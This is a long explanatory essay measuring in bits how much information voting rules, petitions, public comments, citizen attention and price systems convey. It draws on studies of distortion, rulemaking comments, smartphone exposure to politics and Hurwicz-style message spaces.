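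Distortion is a severe test because it measures a voting rule's worst case. Choosing a project at random, which uses no information from voters, has a distortion of at most m, so by this measure a lottery beats plurality voting. But plurality's worst cases require an unlikely arrangement of opinions, so few people would replace elections with lotteries on this basis. The model also assumes that every voter has the same total at stake, although a new road may matter a great deal to the people who live beside it and little to everyone else.

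The result changes if opinions have more structure. Researchers often represent voters and candidates as points in a space, such as positions from left to right, with each voter preferring the nearest candidates. Distortion is then the voters' total distance to the winner divided by their total distance to the best-placed candidate. Without a lottery, the best guarantee a rule can give is 3, however many candidates there are. *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) compares two ways to reach it. One collects full rankings. The other, Plurality Veto, gives each candidate a point for every first-choice vote, and then voters take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those with points left. The last candidate to run out of points wins. Each voter names only a favourite and a veto, which takes fewer than 7 bits with ten candidates.

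This saving makes the vote slower, because the voters have to cast their vetoes one after another. Chen and colleagues shorten the wait by holding small contests within groups of voters, then further contests among the winners. With r rounds, their method guarantees a distortion of 2r − 1, so three rounds give 5.

Voting in a single round is harder. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (Kempe, 2020) shows that a lottery using only voters' first choices can keep the expected distortion below 3. It also proves that without a lottery, if each voter sends b bits about n candidates, the distortion is at least (2n − 4)/b − 1. For a plurality ballot with 100 candidates, this lower bound is about 28.

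### Getting more from the same ballot

Different instructions to voters can change the result even when the ballot's length stays the same. Mandal and colleagues describe earlier work by Caragiannis and Procaccia in which each voter names one option, chosen at random with probability proportional to the value the voter gives it. In the flexible town, most residents would toss a coin between their favourite and the pool. The pool would receive about 410 votes and the library about 10, matching their true worth. As the number of voters grows, the method's distortion approaches 1, though each ballot still carries only 3.3 bits. Caragiannis and Procaccia had software agents in mind, and it is hard to imagine people voting this way.

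Threshold questions are more practical but not necessarily easy. Mandal and colleagues use bits as a stand-in for the mental effort of voting, and acknowledge that the relation between the two needs study. Many people could rank ten projects more easily than decide which are worth 5% of the total, even though the ranking takes more bits.

The counting rule can also waste information in the ballots. Chierichetti and Kleinberg (2011), in *Voting with Limited Information and Many Alternatives*, study groups in which everyone wants the same thing but nobody knows which option will provide it. They imagine n urns, each with a different mixture of red and blue marbles. An experimenter picks one, and each voter privately draws a marble from it, puts it back and votes on which urn it is. In the worst case, identifying the urn by plurality takes on the order of n³ times as many voters (around 1,000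 times as many for ten urns) as a system that lets voters spread their votes over several urns.

A plurality ballot can carry everything each voter knows, since a marble's colour is at most 1 bit and a choice among ten urns can carry 3.3 bits. Voters could agree that a vote for urn 1 means "red" and a vote for urn 2 means "blue", and anyone who knew the code could work out the right urn from the tally. The code wouldn't work under plurality rule, because urn 1 or urn 2 would get the most votes and win.

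## What do petitions, letters and public comments add between elections?

A ballot offers choices that other people have drawn up, on a date the voter does not choose. Petitions, letters and comments on proposed rules let citizens choose the subject and the timing, and they can work much faster than the four-year cycle Tang complains about. The most popular petition of Britain's current Parliament, which called for a general election, opened on 20 November 2024 and passed 100,000 signatures three days later. The official petition site, UK Government and Parliament, records more than 3 million signatures. Parliament debated the petition on 6 January 2025. The government replied that it had won a mandate in July 2024 and would carry on with its manifesto.

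### What a signature carries

The British site publishes unusually full counts. The government answers petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers debating those that reach 100,000. In April 2026, UK Government and Parliament's *Petitions* page listed 282 petitions with an answer and 20 waiting for one. Parliament had debated 52, had yet to debate 16 and had left one undebated. The numbers assigned to petitions in this Parliament started near 700,000 and had reached 775,067 by August, so people had drafted about 75,000. Roughly one draft in 250 reached the first threshold and one in 1,100 the second. Many drafts never get the five supporters they need before moderators will look at them. Moderators also reject many, including 56% between 2011 and 2019.

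Signing a petition is a yes-or-no choice, and nearly everybody doesn't sign. If 100,000 of Britain's 69 million people sign a petition, the entropy of each person's choice is about 0.016 bits. For the general election petition, it is about 0.26 bits. People who don't sign may also be opposed, indifferent or unaware that the petition exists. Someone proposed adding an "oppose" button to the petition site for this reason, but the proposal was rejected.

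Starting a petition conveys much more than signing one. The text of "Do not introduce Digital ID cards", which nearly 3 million people signed, is about 440 characters long. At Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character, its author sent about 440 bits, and the other signers could only endorse what the author wrote. Choosing which of 2,000 open petitions to sign could carry up to 11 bits, but it carries less on average because most people sign the few that are already popular.

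Even people who write their own petitions may not express what they want. In the Hansard Society's *Do petitions work?* (2025), Helen Jones, the first chair of the House of Commons petitions committee, describes a petition about road tax for young drivers. When the committee met its author, they learned that the problem was that young people in the countryside could not get to work or training, because cars were expensive to run and public transport was poor.

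The site also shows how many people have signed in each of the 650 constituencies. The national total can hold at most 26 bits, but the local totals together can hold about 11,000. Jamie Stone, the committee's current chair, told the Hansard Society that a member who sees 2,000 local signatures may attend the debate to avoid upsetting the people who signed. Some debates now have standing room only.

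### A thousand copies of one letter

Advocacy groups often give supporters a text to send under their own names. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that short form comments submitted to US agencies on AI-related matters had a median length of 113 words. At five characters a word and 1 bit per character, such a comment holds about 565 bits. If 1,000 people send the same text, an official who has read one copy can predict the rest almost perfectly. The other 999 copies add little except the number of senders, which takes 10 bits, so all 1,000 together hold about 575 bits rather than 565,000.

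The number of letters gives some indication of how strongly people feel, because sending one takes effort and people who hardly care won't bother. It is similar in this way to the extra mark for strong support that Mandal and colleagues propose adding to a ballot. But the number also depends on how many people the organizer can reach, and one click shows much less commitment than an evening spent writing. A letter in a citizen's own words is better evidence on both points.

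Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the US Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, which preserves nearly all the content. By October 2026 the agency had received 121,798 comments on a rule about protected waters and posted 2,095, including 47 that each represented a mass campaign.

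Until September 2026, comment counts on Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, were also unreliable. The site asked anyone who attached a file to a comment how many people it represented, accepted answers up to 999,999, and added that number to the total. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) describes a test in which one submission raised a count from 310 to over a million. News outlets had reported about 500,000 comments on a proposed rule for federal grants, but the agency posted only 164,654. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that the site's operator removed the question on 4 September. They also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules and found that most of the counts matched closely, so inflated totals seem to have been rare.

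### How large the American channels are

Marcum and Paine count an average of 1.52 million published comments a year on Regulations.gov from 2016 to 2025, up from 279,000 a year in the previous eight years. A small number of proposals attract most of them. Some agencies run their own sites, so Spangher, Peale and colleagues gathered comments from 16 federal systems in *DOCKET* (2026). They found 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, including 30.6 million to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

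Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, testified at a December 2025 hearing that Congress receives more than 81 million calls a year (Committee on House Administration, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, 2026). Spread evenly over 541 members and delegates, that is about 150,000 calls each, or 600 every working day. If staff log each call as support for or opposition to one of 1,000 bills, each entry takes 11 bits.

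| US channel, one year | Calculation | Bits | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General elections | Entropy of the ballots | 6 × 10⁸ | Message entropy |
| Calls to Congress, as logged | 81 million × 11 bits | 9 × 10⁸ | Message size |
| Regulations.gov comments, if no two were alike | 1.52 million × 565 bits | 9 × 10⁸ | Message entropy, without duplication |
| Claims in comments, after grouping copies | 1.36 million × 100 bits | 1 × 10⁸ | Message entropy |

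The last row is based on the 13.6 million specific claims that Spangher and colleagues extracted from the decade's comments after grouping near-identical ones, with an assumed length of about 20 words per claim. Many claims still repeat one another, so this figure may be too high. Long submissions from companies and law firms would raise the figure in the row above. Calls and comments together probably carry about as much as elections, to the nearest power of ten.

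Petitions, letters and public comments come from far fewer people than votes do. Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, told the Committee on House Administration that at best one in five citizens had contacted their House member in the past year. Neblo's written testimony, *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025), gives the figure as one in seven. Neblo says most of the others are frustrated because they think Congress listens only to organized interests and party activists. As they withdraw, those groups make up more of what Congress hears.

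### From the inbox to the decision

A two-minute call could carry about 1,600 bits at the rate Zheng and Meister estimate for listening to English. The log entry contains perhaps 11 of them, plus the caller's name and address. One staff member described the job to The Fulcrum as "me entering their info into a database". LegBranch's *Managing constituent correspondence* explains that whether the member receives anything more depends on how the office organizes its correspondence. An office that records only "for" and "against" cannot later find out why people objected.

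Requests for personal help are different, because one message can resolve the sender's problem. Norma Torres, a representative from California, told the hearing that her office had recovered more than $23 million for constituents by August 2025. She considered the need for this help a failure of the agencies that should have paid them. Adding up such cases can also show which agencies are failing. The House is testing a system called CaseCompass that pools anonymized cases so offices can spot trends, and a report covered by Roll Call (2026) recommends completing it.

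Spangher and colleagues have made the best measurement of how comments affect decisions. They used language models to split proposed and final rules into provisions and comments into claims, then matched each claim to the provisions it addressed and to any reply from the agency. About 18% of comments matched a reply. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, agreed in part with 11% and disagreed with 35%.

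They also looked for commenters' words in the final rules. When an agency had modified a provision, it adopted wording from 10.8% of the comments on the provision and addressed the substance of another 11.8% in its own words. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. Human checkers confirmed 80% of a sample of 70 wording labels.

These percentages overstate a typical comment's chance of changing a rule, because they leave out comments on provisions that stayed the same. Of the provisions that survived into the final rule, agencies left about 80,000 unchanged and modified about 12,000. The study also has no comparison group, and an agency may have already planned a change or heard the same suggestion in a meeting. Shared wording is good evidence that officials read and used some comments, but it can't show how many rules would have been different without those comments.

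Evidence on petitions consists mainly of cases. The BBC's *Clarkson for PM, attacks on police dogs* describes a petition for tougher penalties after a fleeing suspect stabbed a police dog. It gained 130,000 signatures in 11 days, and a new law took effect within three years. The dog's handler says that members of Parliament would not have supported the campaign without the petition. In the petitions committee's first decade, 162 petitions led to debates, but members cannot vote in the room where these debates are held. One critic told the BBC that the system gives "the illusion of a feedback loop".

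### Comments that no citizen wrote

Fake comments were a problem before language models could write them. In 2017, the FCC received about 25 million comments on its proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) recounts that telecom companies had hired firms that filed comments under the names of invented and dead people. That proceeding produced more than half of the comments in the *DOCKET* collection. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in some American communities were receiving many apparently fake comments against renewable energy in 2026.

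Language models make copied letters harder to recognize. Spangher and colleagues grouped form letters by detecting near-identical text. A campaign that had a model reword every letter would probably avoid detection, and its letters would appear to carry half a million bits instead of 575.

Honest use of a model can also make a letter longer without adding information about what anyone wants. Suppose a resident types "object to the new parking rule" and a model turns this into a 400-word letter. By the usual count, the letter holds 2,000 bits. But if the model knew nothing else about the resident, the data processing inequality implies that the letter reveals no more about their wishes than the six-word instruction did.

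Language models do not argue as the public does. Spangher and colleagues asked several models how proposed rules should change and compared the answers with real comments. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched something a person had said. The models were less specific than people and cited less evidence and personal experience. Most models agreed most often with government and industry commenters and least often with labour unions. They matched up to 68% of the claims made by government bodies but as few as 26% of those made by unions. Asking the models to play particular kinds of people did not remove this skew. A citizen who lets a model choose the arguments may therefore send an agency views closer to the agency's own.

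### Tools for sorting and asking

At least seven federal agencies use AI to help analyse comments, which gives software some influence over what officials notice. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports former officials' warnings that courts may overturn rules made with such tools. Noveck advised Congress to use AI to sort and organize messages but not to make decisions. Sorting can still lose information, since a summary of main themes might omit the one comment that identifies a legal error.

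Brazil's Senate has used such tools on a large scale. It invites the public to submit questions for hearings, and AI helps staff remove duplicates and group similar questions. It received 46,000 questions for 546 hearings in 2023 and 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024, so the average per hearing rose from 84 to 157. Staff told Noveck that senators call to ask for the list when it is late, so they evidently want the questions, though this doesn't show what effect the answers have on laws.

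Other tools collect better information in the first place. On Pol.is, an online platform, participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Someone who votes on 50 statements sends up to 79 bits. People can support an existing statement instead of rewriting it, and opponents can record their disagreement, which they can't do on a petition. The software then groups people who vote alike and searches for statements that several groups support. vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation process, used Pol.is in 2015 to discuss rules for ride-hailing services such as Uber.

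Boston is deploying a tool called Open Feedback that asks residents clarifying questions before passing their comments to the right department. Their answers can add information about what they want, which a model can't do by padding out a short instruction.

Neblo's institute runs online town halls where citizens prepare for and then hold a discussion with their representative. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and 94% called the forums very valuable for democracy. Participants have reason to like being heard, and Neblo has an interest in the format, but citizens surveyed by the institute also rated such forums above mass emails and social media. In the same survey, 80% said that AI chatbots were not acceptable for matters of substance. Neblo told the committee that members of Congress and their staff valued the forums too, but did not have the time to keep holding them.

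## How much attention do citizens have for public decisions?

Ballots, petitions and letters can carry only the opinions people have formed, and forming an opinion takes attention. Economists have argued since the 1950s that most citizens have good reason to pay very little attention to public decisions. Researchers can now measure some of this attention directly by recording what appears on people's phones.

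### Why ignorance can be rational

The economist Anthony Downs treated information as something with a cost. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), he assumed that each citizen votes for the party they expect to bring them the most benefits. Studying the parties then pays only if it leads to a better vote and that vote decides the election. As a formula,

net return from study = p × q × B − C

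Here p is the chance that one vote decides the election, q is how much studying raises the chance of picking the better party, B is what the better party is worth to the voter, and C is the cost of studying.

*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates p, the chance that one vote decides the election, using state polls from a week before the 2008 presidential election. For each state, it multiplies the chance that the state would be necessary for victory by the chance that its vote would be tied in that case. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In the states where a vote was most likely to be decisive, such as New Mexico and Virginia, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

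Suppose the better president is worth $10,000 to a voter, and an hour of study raises the voter's chance of picking that candidate by 10 percentage points. The hour returns $10,000 × 0.1 ÷ 60 million, or about 0.002 cents. If the voter values an hour at $20, the better president would have to be worth $12 billion to that one person to justify the effort.

Everyone else faces the same calculation. Downs pointed out, in a passage of his book quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2017), that voters enjoy the benefits of a well-informed electorate whether or not they help to inform it. Each therefore leaves the work to others, which is known as rational ignorance, and "the election does not reflect the true consent of the governed".

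Larcinese notes in *Redistribution with Rationally Informed Voters* that the same argument implies people should not bother to vote, so the theory has to attribute both voting and reading the news to personal taste. Yet about 155 million Americans voted in 2024.

The result also changes if voters care about other people. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) presents a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that in a single-stage election with a real contest, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than 1 in the number of voters. The total benefit of a better winner grows with the population about as fast as that chance shrinks. If the better president is worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, the hour of study in the example is worth about $57 to the country. But this argument doesn't apply to a voter in a safe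 state such as California, where Gelman puts the chance of a tie at far less than 1 in 20 million.

Downs also expected costly information to make influence unequal. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), he argued that a government whose voters were perfectly informed would give every citizen's preferences the same weight. Once information has a cost, people who can afford to supply facts to undecided voters influence votes besides their own, and they supply only the facts that favour their side. Parties also do more for people who care intensely about one policy, because they are likely to vote on it alone.

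### Attention as a budget in bits

Much political information is now free, but people still have to read and absorb it. Rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced to economics in 2003, models this limit. It assumes that people have a limited capacity in bits and use it where it benefits them most. Learning something takes up capacity in proportion to how much it reduces entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

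Suppose a voter expects a candidate to propose a property tax of $2,000 a year, give or take $400. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the information gained is

bits = ½ log₂(variance before ÷ variance after)

One bit narrows the uncertainty from $400 to $200, a second to $100 and a third to $50. Each bit takes the same attention but removes less uncertainty than the one before, so at some point the voter stops gathering information.

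Matějka and Tabellini (2021), in *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters*, built this cost into a model of an election. Two candidates who care only about winning choose their policies. Voters can predict roughly what each candidate will propose, but the actual proposals vary at random, and voters decide how closely to watch each part of them. A voter's attention to a policy, ξ, is the share of the variance that they remove:

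ξ = 1 − λ/(u²σ²)

Here λ is the cost of attention, u is how much a small change in the policy matters to the voter, and σ² is the initial variance. Attention cannot fall below a small minimum, which represents news that people can't avoid. A candidate gains by pleasing a group only to the extent that the group notices, so each group's influence is its size multiplied by its attention.

Suppose 80% of a town's voters want to spend $10 a head on the library and 20% want to spend $60. Each voter's loss grows with the square of the distance between the policy and their wish. If following the issue took no effort, both candidates would propose the average, $20. That is $40 from what the minority wants and only $10 from what the majority wants, so minority voters have more reason to follow the issue. With λ/σ² set at 105, each minority voter takes in 1.8 bits about the issue, which removes 91%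 of the uncertainty, while each majority voter takes in about half a bit, which removes 53%. This difference gives the minority 30% of the influence with 20% of the votes, and the candidates settle on $25.

Groups gain in this way if they hold extreme views or are small enough for candidates to neglect. This result depends on voters' losses growing faster than the distance between a policy and what they want. Commercial media may push the other way, since they earn more by informing large groups. Matějka and Tabellini leave open which effect is stronger.

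The prediction also fits American survey data from 2012 and 2016. People with extreme views on government spending, globalization and civil rights rated their attention to politics about 20% above average. This is a correlation based on self-reports, but it held after controlling for education, income and party.

The model avoids Downs's problem by assuming that voters choose how much attention to give as if their own vote would decide the election, perhaps because they feel a duty to choose well. If they instead allowed for a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it, the effect would be the same as multiplying the cost of attention by 60 million, and nearly everyone would give only the minimum attention.

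### Why public goods lose

When an election covers several policies, voters also choose which ones to watch. Suppose a town has farmers, homeowners and pensioners, each with their own tax break, and flood defences that protect them all equally. Everybody wants the same defences, so voters expect both candidates to get them about right and see little reason to check. Each group watches its own tax break closely, because the other groups want to keep it small, and watches the other tax breaks less.

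A candidate can therefore spend less on flood defences and more on all three tax breaks, because each group notices its own tax break but hardly notices the cut to flood defences. Both candidates do this, even though another policy would leave everyone better off. Matějka and Tabellini prove that, in their model, candidates provide too little of the public good and rely too much on general taxes that harm the economy.

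More detailed information can make policy worse. A farmer who waits through a television bulletin for an item on farm subsidies also hears about pensions, but a website about farm subsidies lets him skip the other news. Matějka and Tabellini model this by grouping news about several tax breaks into bundles and requiring voters to give every item in a bundle equal attention. In their model, policy gets worse as the bundles get smaller and is best when a single bundle contains everything. Policy also improves when it is easier for voters to learn about other groups' benefits, and worsens when it is easier to learn about their own.

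### How much politics appears on a phone

People are poor judges of how much news they see, so researchers have begun to record screens directly. *Identification, Impacts, and Opportunities of Three Common Measurement Considerations when using Digital Trace Data* (Muise, Ram and colleagues, 2023) studied 115 Americans whose phones took a screenshot every five seconds for two weeks between October 2019 and January 2020. The researchers labelled about 125,000 of the 4.9 million screenshots by hand and trained a program to classify the rest. They defined politics broadly, including satire, foreign affairs and hate speech.

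Political content took up 1.68% of the average participant's screen time, and only 9% of it came through news apps. Almost half the encounters lasted five seconds, the shortest time the method could detect, and 63% lasted ten seconds or less. *Most political content on smartphones appears in brief, fleeting bursts* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a later paper on the same project, which found that screens were on for an average of 4.6 hours a day and that about 93,000 screenshots were political. That works out at about five minutes of politics per person per day. Many participants saw only seconds of politics a day, but a few people raised the average a lot, including one who saw more than an hour.

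Aridor, Dekel and colleagues (2026), in *Digital News Consumption*, measured a much larger group during the 2024 presidential campaign. Software on several thousand Android phones checked every three seconds for more than 500 election-related words and names. There were 1,170 users a day on average, according to Kellogg Insight's *Political News?* (2025). The median user came across 13.2 of these terms a day, fewer than in one typical *New York Times* article about the election. The terms were on screen for 21 seconds out of 5.54 hours of phone use.

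The median user saw the names of members of Congress for a total of 0.4 seconds a day. The 100 most-seen celebrities got almost ten times as much exposure as the 100 most-seen politicians. Political economists, political scientists and forecasters had expected the median user to see about 45 minutes of election content a day.

The first study's sample is small, and the second covers Android users who had installed an app, mostly to manage their screen time. Aridor and colleagues compared these users with other Americans and found no sign that they were less interested in politics. The keywords appeared in about 98% of the election articles the researchers checked, so the software probably missed little text. The first study's figure of five minutes is higher than the second's 21 seconds partly because one is an average and the other a median, and partly because the first study defined politics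 more broadly.

### Converting seconds into bits

Zheng and Meister's highest estimate for reading English is 45 bits a second. Multiplying this by the time election terms were on screen gives an upper bound on how much information each person could have taken in.

| Phone user | Seconds a day | Upper bound in bits a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2 | 90 |
| Median | 21 | 950 |
| 90th percentile | 114 | 5,100 |

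The calculation assumes that people were reading election text at full speed whenever a keyword was visible, but many were scrolling past. Muise and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer than 20% of people remembered an advertisement after ten seconds of exposure, compared with 97% after four minutes.

These figures are upper bounds for phone use only. NTNU's *Why Data Tracking Provides a Much Less Accurate Picture of Media Exposure* notes that tracking misses television and printed newspapers. At 13 bits a second for listening, one half-hour news programme could carry 23,000 bits, about 25 times the daily upper bound for the median phone user.

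The screenshot study's average of five minutes a day gives a total of about 10¹⁵ bits a year for the country's 240 million eligible adults. This is message size, and the entropy would be far lower because millions of people see the same headlines.

### Is attention or the ballot the tighter limit?

Over the 65 days of the campaign that Aridor and colleagues studied, the median user could have taken in at most 60,000 bits about the election on their phone. A typical ballot carries far less, about 9 bits, but a voter may need hundreds or thousands of bits about two candidates to make a one-bit choice well.

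Attention varies between contests. Even an inattentive voter sees a good deal about presidential candidates over several months but can express only about one bit of what they think, so the ballot limits them more than attention does. In 65 days, the median user saw the names of members of Congress for a total of 26 seconds, and contests further down the ballot probably got less. Letting voters score these candidates from 0 to 5 would allow them to express more, but few would know enough to use the extra capacity.

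Lack of time doesn't explain this. A 100-word summary of a ballot measure holds about 500 bits and takes less than 20 seconds to read, so a voter could read five in a minute and a half. Aridor and colleagues also found that differences between people accounted for 78% of the variation in exposure they could explain, and differences between apps for 22%. People in swing states saw 88% more election content than people elsewhere, which fits Downs's theory but could also be due to heavier advertising. Most of the exposure on election day came after the polls had closed.

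### Party labels and specialists

Voters can choose reasonably well without studying each contest if they can get enough information from something quick to read, such as the party label beside a candidate's name. Someone who knows which party generally suits them can vote in twelve partisan races in seconds, and most of what they would learn from reading about each candidate might not change their vote.

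Relying on party labels works only if candidates of the same party hold similar positions and the voter's picture of the party is up to date. Labels don't help in primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party, or in nonpartisan contests, and they help less with ballot measures. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* argues that information shortcuts fail to make up for voters' ignorance and sometimes make its effects worse.

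Citizens can also divide up the subjects they follow. Political scientists call the people who follow one subject closely an "issue public". Matějka and Tabellini cite evidence that ethnic minorities know more about racial issues than other Americans do, and they expect even unorganized groups such as homeowners to have a strong influence on the taxes that affect them. Every subject could then have informed voters, even if no voter was informed about many subjects. But the flood defences in the example have no issue public, because everyone has the same stake in them. Issue publics also press for their own benefits, which can lead to the overspending on tax breaks in the model.

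### When the uninformed stay at home

If people who know little abstain, the average voter is better informed than the average citizen. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray 2013) analyses why someone might abstain even when voting takes no time or effort. Suppose everyone in a town wants the flood plan that works best, and one resident is only 55% sure which plan that is. Other voters know more, so the better plan is usually ahead and is more likely to lead by one vote than to trail by one. An extra vote for the worse plan is therefore more likely to change the result than an extra vote for the better plan, so the resident may do more good by abstaining.

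In McMurray's model, people with below-average knowledge still vote even in very large electorates, because many weak opinions together add useful information. In simple examples, turnout settles at 50% to 60%, which is close to turnout in real elections and also gives the best decision.

The argument holds only if voters share a goal and know how well informed they are. An overconfident resident will vote despite knowing little. When people want different things, those who abstain lose influence to those who vote. The survey evidence suggests that the most attentive citizens tend to have more extreme views.

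### When errors cancel

On the most optimistic view, individual ignorance hardly matters because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. The mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

Suppose 10,000 people vote on two flood plans. Two hundred of them know which is better, and the other 9,800 toss coins. The coin-tossers typically favor one plan or the other by only about 100 votes, so the plan backed by the informed 2% wins about 98% of the time.

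Now suppose a misleading advertisement leads 52% of the uninformed voters, instead of 50%, to choose the worse plan. Their votes then favor the worse plan by an average of 392, which exceeds the 200 informed votes, and the worse plan wins about 97% of the time. With more voters of the same kind, it would win even more often.

A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the benefit of numbers. If every pair of voters' errors has correlation r, then n voters are worth about

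n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 150 million voters are worth no more than 100. If each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 58% of the time, compared with near certainty if they were independent.

Some correlation between voters' errors seems unavoidable. *Information, Rationality, and Politics*, a thesis on Downs, argues that voters' biases may be systematic, so there is no reason to expect them to average out. Downs's persuaders aim to move many voters in the same direction. Voters may also increasingly rely on the same few AI systems. Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues (2026), in *How Americans Spend Their Time Online*, found that tools such as ChatGPT took up 2.9% of Americans' browsing time on desktop computers, compared with 2.5% for news sites. If many people asked the same chatbot about a ballot measure, they could all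 receive the same error. Voters who save attention by following the same party label also make the same mistakes.

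## How much communication does a price system need?

A manufacturer can respond sensibly to a shortage of tin without knowing that there is one, whereas a voter can't judge a plan for flood defences without learning something about them. *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), uses the tin example to argue against central planning. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, so users of tin economize or switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Only a few people know the cause, and the others don't need to know whether demand rose or supply fell.

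Hayek was concerned with "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and official statistics lose much of it by lumping together things that differ in location or quality. He concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions, but that they need some way to fit their plans to everyone else's. Prices give them the information for this in a very condensed form, and Hayek thought it "more than a metaphor" to call them a system of telecommunications. He did not calculate how much information this system has to carry.

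### Proposals that traders can check

The economist Leonid Hurwicz began to make the question exact in 1960. In his approach, an announcer posts a proposal, and each trader compares it with their own tastes and possessions and answers yes or no. If everyone says yes, the trades go ahead. The message space is the set of proposals the announcer can post. It must be large enough that, whatever the traders' tastes and possessions, it includes at least one proposal that everyone accepts and that gives a good result. Its size is measured by how many real numbers it takes to write down a proposal.

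In a competitive market, a proposal consists of prices and trades. Each trader accepts if they prefer no other trade they can afford at those prices. In *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, Hammond (2004) gives the size of this message space as n(k − 1) for n traders and k goods.

Only relative prices matter, so one good can serve as money, and the other k − 1 goods need a price. The proposal must also state how much of those k − 1 goods each trader gains or gives up. It can leave out the money good, because each trader's purchases must cost as much as their sales bring in. It can also leave out the last trader, who has to supply whatever the others gain and take whatever they give up. The total is

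(k − 1) + (n − 1)(k − 1) = n(k − 1)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla trade cheese, apples, firewood and bread, using bread as money. A plus sign in the table means the trader receives the good.

| Good | Price in loaves | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese, kilos | 4 | −3 | +2 | +1 |
| Apples, kilos | 1 | +4 | −7 | +3 |
| Firewood, bundles | 2 | +2 | +1 | −3 |
| Bread, loaves | 1 | +4 | −3 | −1 |

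The announcer needs to post only nine numbers: the prices of cheese, apples and firewood, and Ana's and Ben's trades in those three goods. These determine the rest. For example, Ana earns 12 loaves from her cheese and spends 8 on apples and firewood, so she takes home 4. Before saying yes, she checks that one more kilo of cheese is worth exactly 4 loaves to her. She doesn't need to say why she wants apples or how much cheese she has left.

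Asking the traders for all their private information would take more numbers. Even if each trader spent a fixed share of their wealth on each of the four goods, describing one trader would take seven numbers, three for the shares (the fourth follows) and four for the amounts of each good they own. Three traders would take 21 numbers, and more complicated tastes could require arbitrarily many.

### What is minimal, and under which conditions

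In 1974 Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter proved that any other mechanism needs at least n(k − 1) numbers to meet the same three requirements. The outcome must be Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could gain without somebody else losing, and it must leave no trader worse off than if they had not traded. Traders must base their answers only on their own circumstances.

The proof covers economies in which people care only about their own consumption, so there are no externalities (effects on people outside a trade). Preferences must be convex, which roughly means that people like a mixture at least as well as the extremes. Production must be convex too, which rules out a firm whose unit costs fall as it grows, because at a given price its most profitable output may be either nothing or as much as it can produce.

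The result also needs a smoothness condition. Without one, a mechanism could encode two numbers as one by alternating their digits, so that 0.30 and 0.50 became 0.3500. Nisan and Segal point out in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (2006) that a tiny error in such a message can greatly change its meaning. For example, 0.3499 would decode as 0.39 and 0.49. Mount and Reiter ruled this out by requiring that small changes in the traders' circumstances need only small changes in the message.

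Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, showed that the result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one Walker considers best, but fails under others. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) shows that the minimum also applies to economies with production.

Mount and Reiter left open whether a different mechanism, such as one that moved wealth between traders before they traded, could meet the requirements with just as few numbers. In 1982 James Jordan proved that, under slightly stronger technical conditions, any mechanism that meets them with n(k − 1) numbers is the competitive mechanism in another notation. Hammond notes that Jordan also gave examples showing that the extra conditions were necessary.

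These theorems count the numbers needed to check a proposal, assuming the announcer already has the right proposal. Real traders have to find it, perhaps by raising and lowering prices until supply meets demand. They may also lie to get a better price. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, calculated the smallest message space that still gives the competitive result when traders act strategically. It is roughly n(k − 1) + k/(n − 1), or 11 numbers instead of nine for Ana, Ben and Carla.

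### From real numbers to bits

A real number can have endless decimals and hold any amount of information, so "nine real numbers" does not specify a number of bits. Hurwicz and Marschak (2003) point out in *Comparing finite mechanisms* that nobody can transmit such numbers exactly. They therefore studied mechanisms with rounded messages and measured how much communication each requires by the number of different messages it might need, which determines its message size in bits.

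They found that the older way of counting still ranks mechanisms correctly when the rounding is fine enough. If two mechanisms lead to the same trades and one needs more real numbers, its rounded version makes larger errors for the same amount of communication. They also compared price-like mechanisms with ones that ask people to reveal everything about their circumstances. Full revelation requires more communication, and the gap grows without limit as it takes more numbers to describe those circumstances.

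Nisan and Segal give a conversion rule for problems in which value can be measured in money. To come within a small fraction ε of the best total value, a mechanism with d real numbers needs about

d × log₂(1/ε) bits

Sending nine numbers with an error of 0.1% takes about 90 bits. Full revelation requires sending 21 numbers, so the same 90 bits would leave just over 4 bits for each, enough for a precision of only about 1 in 20.

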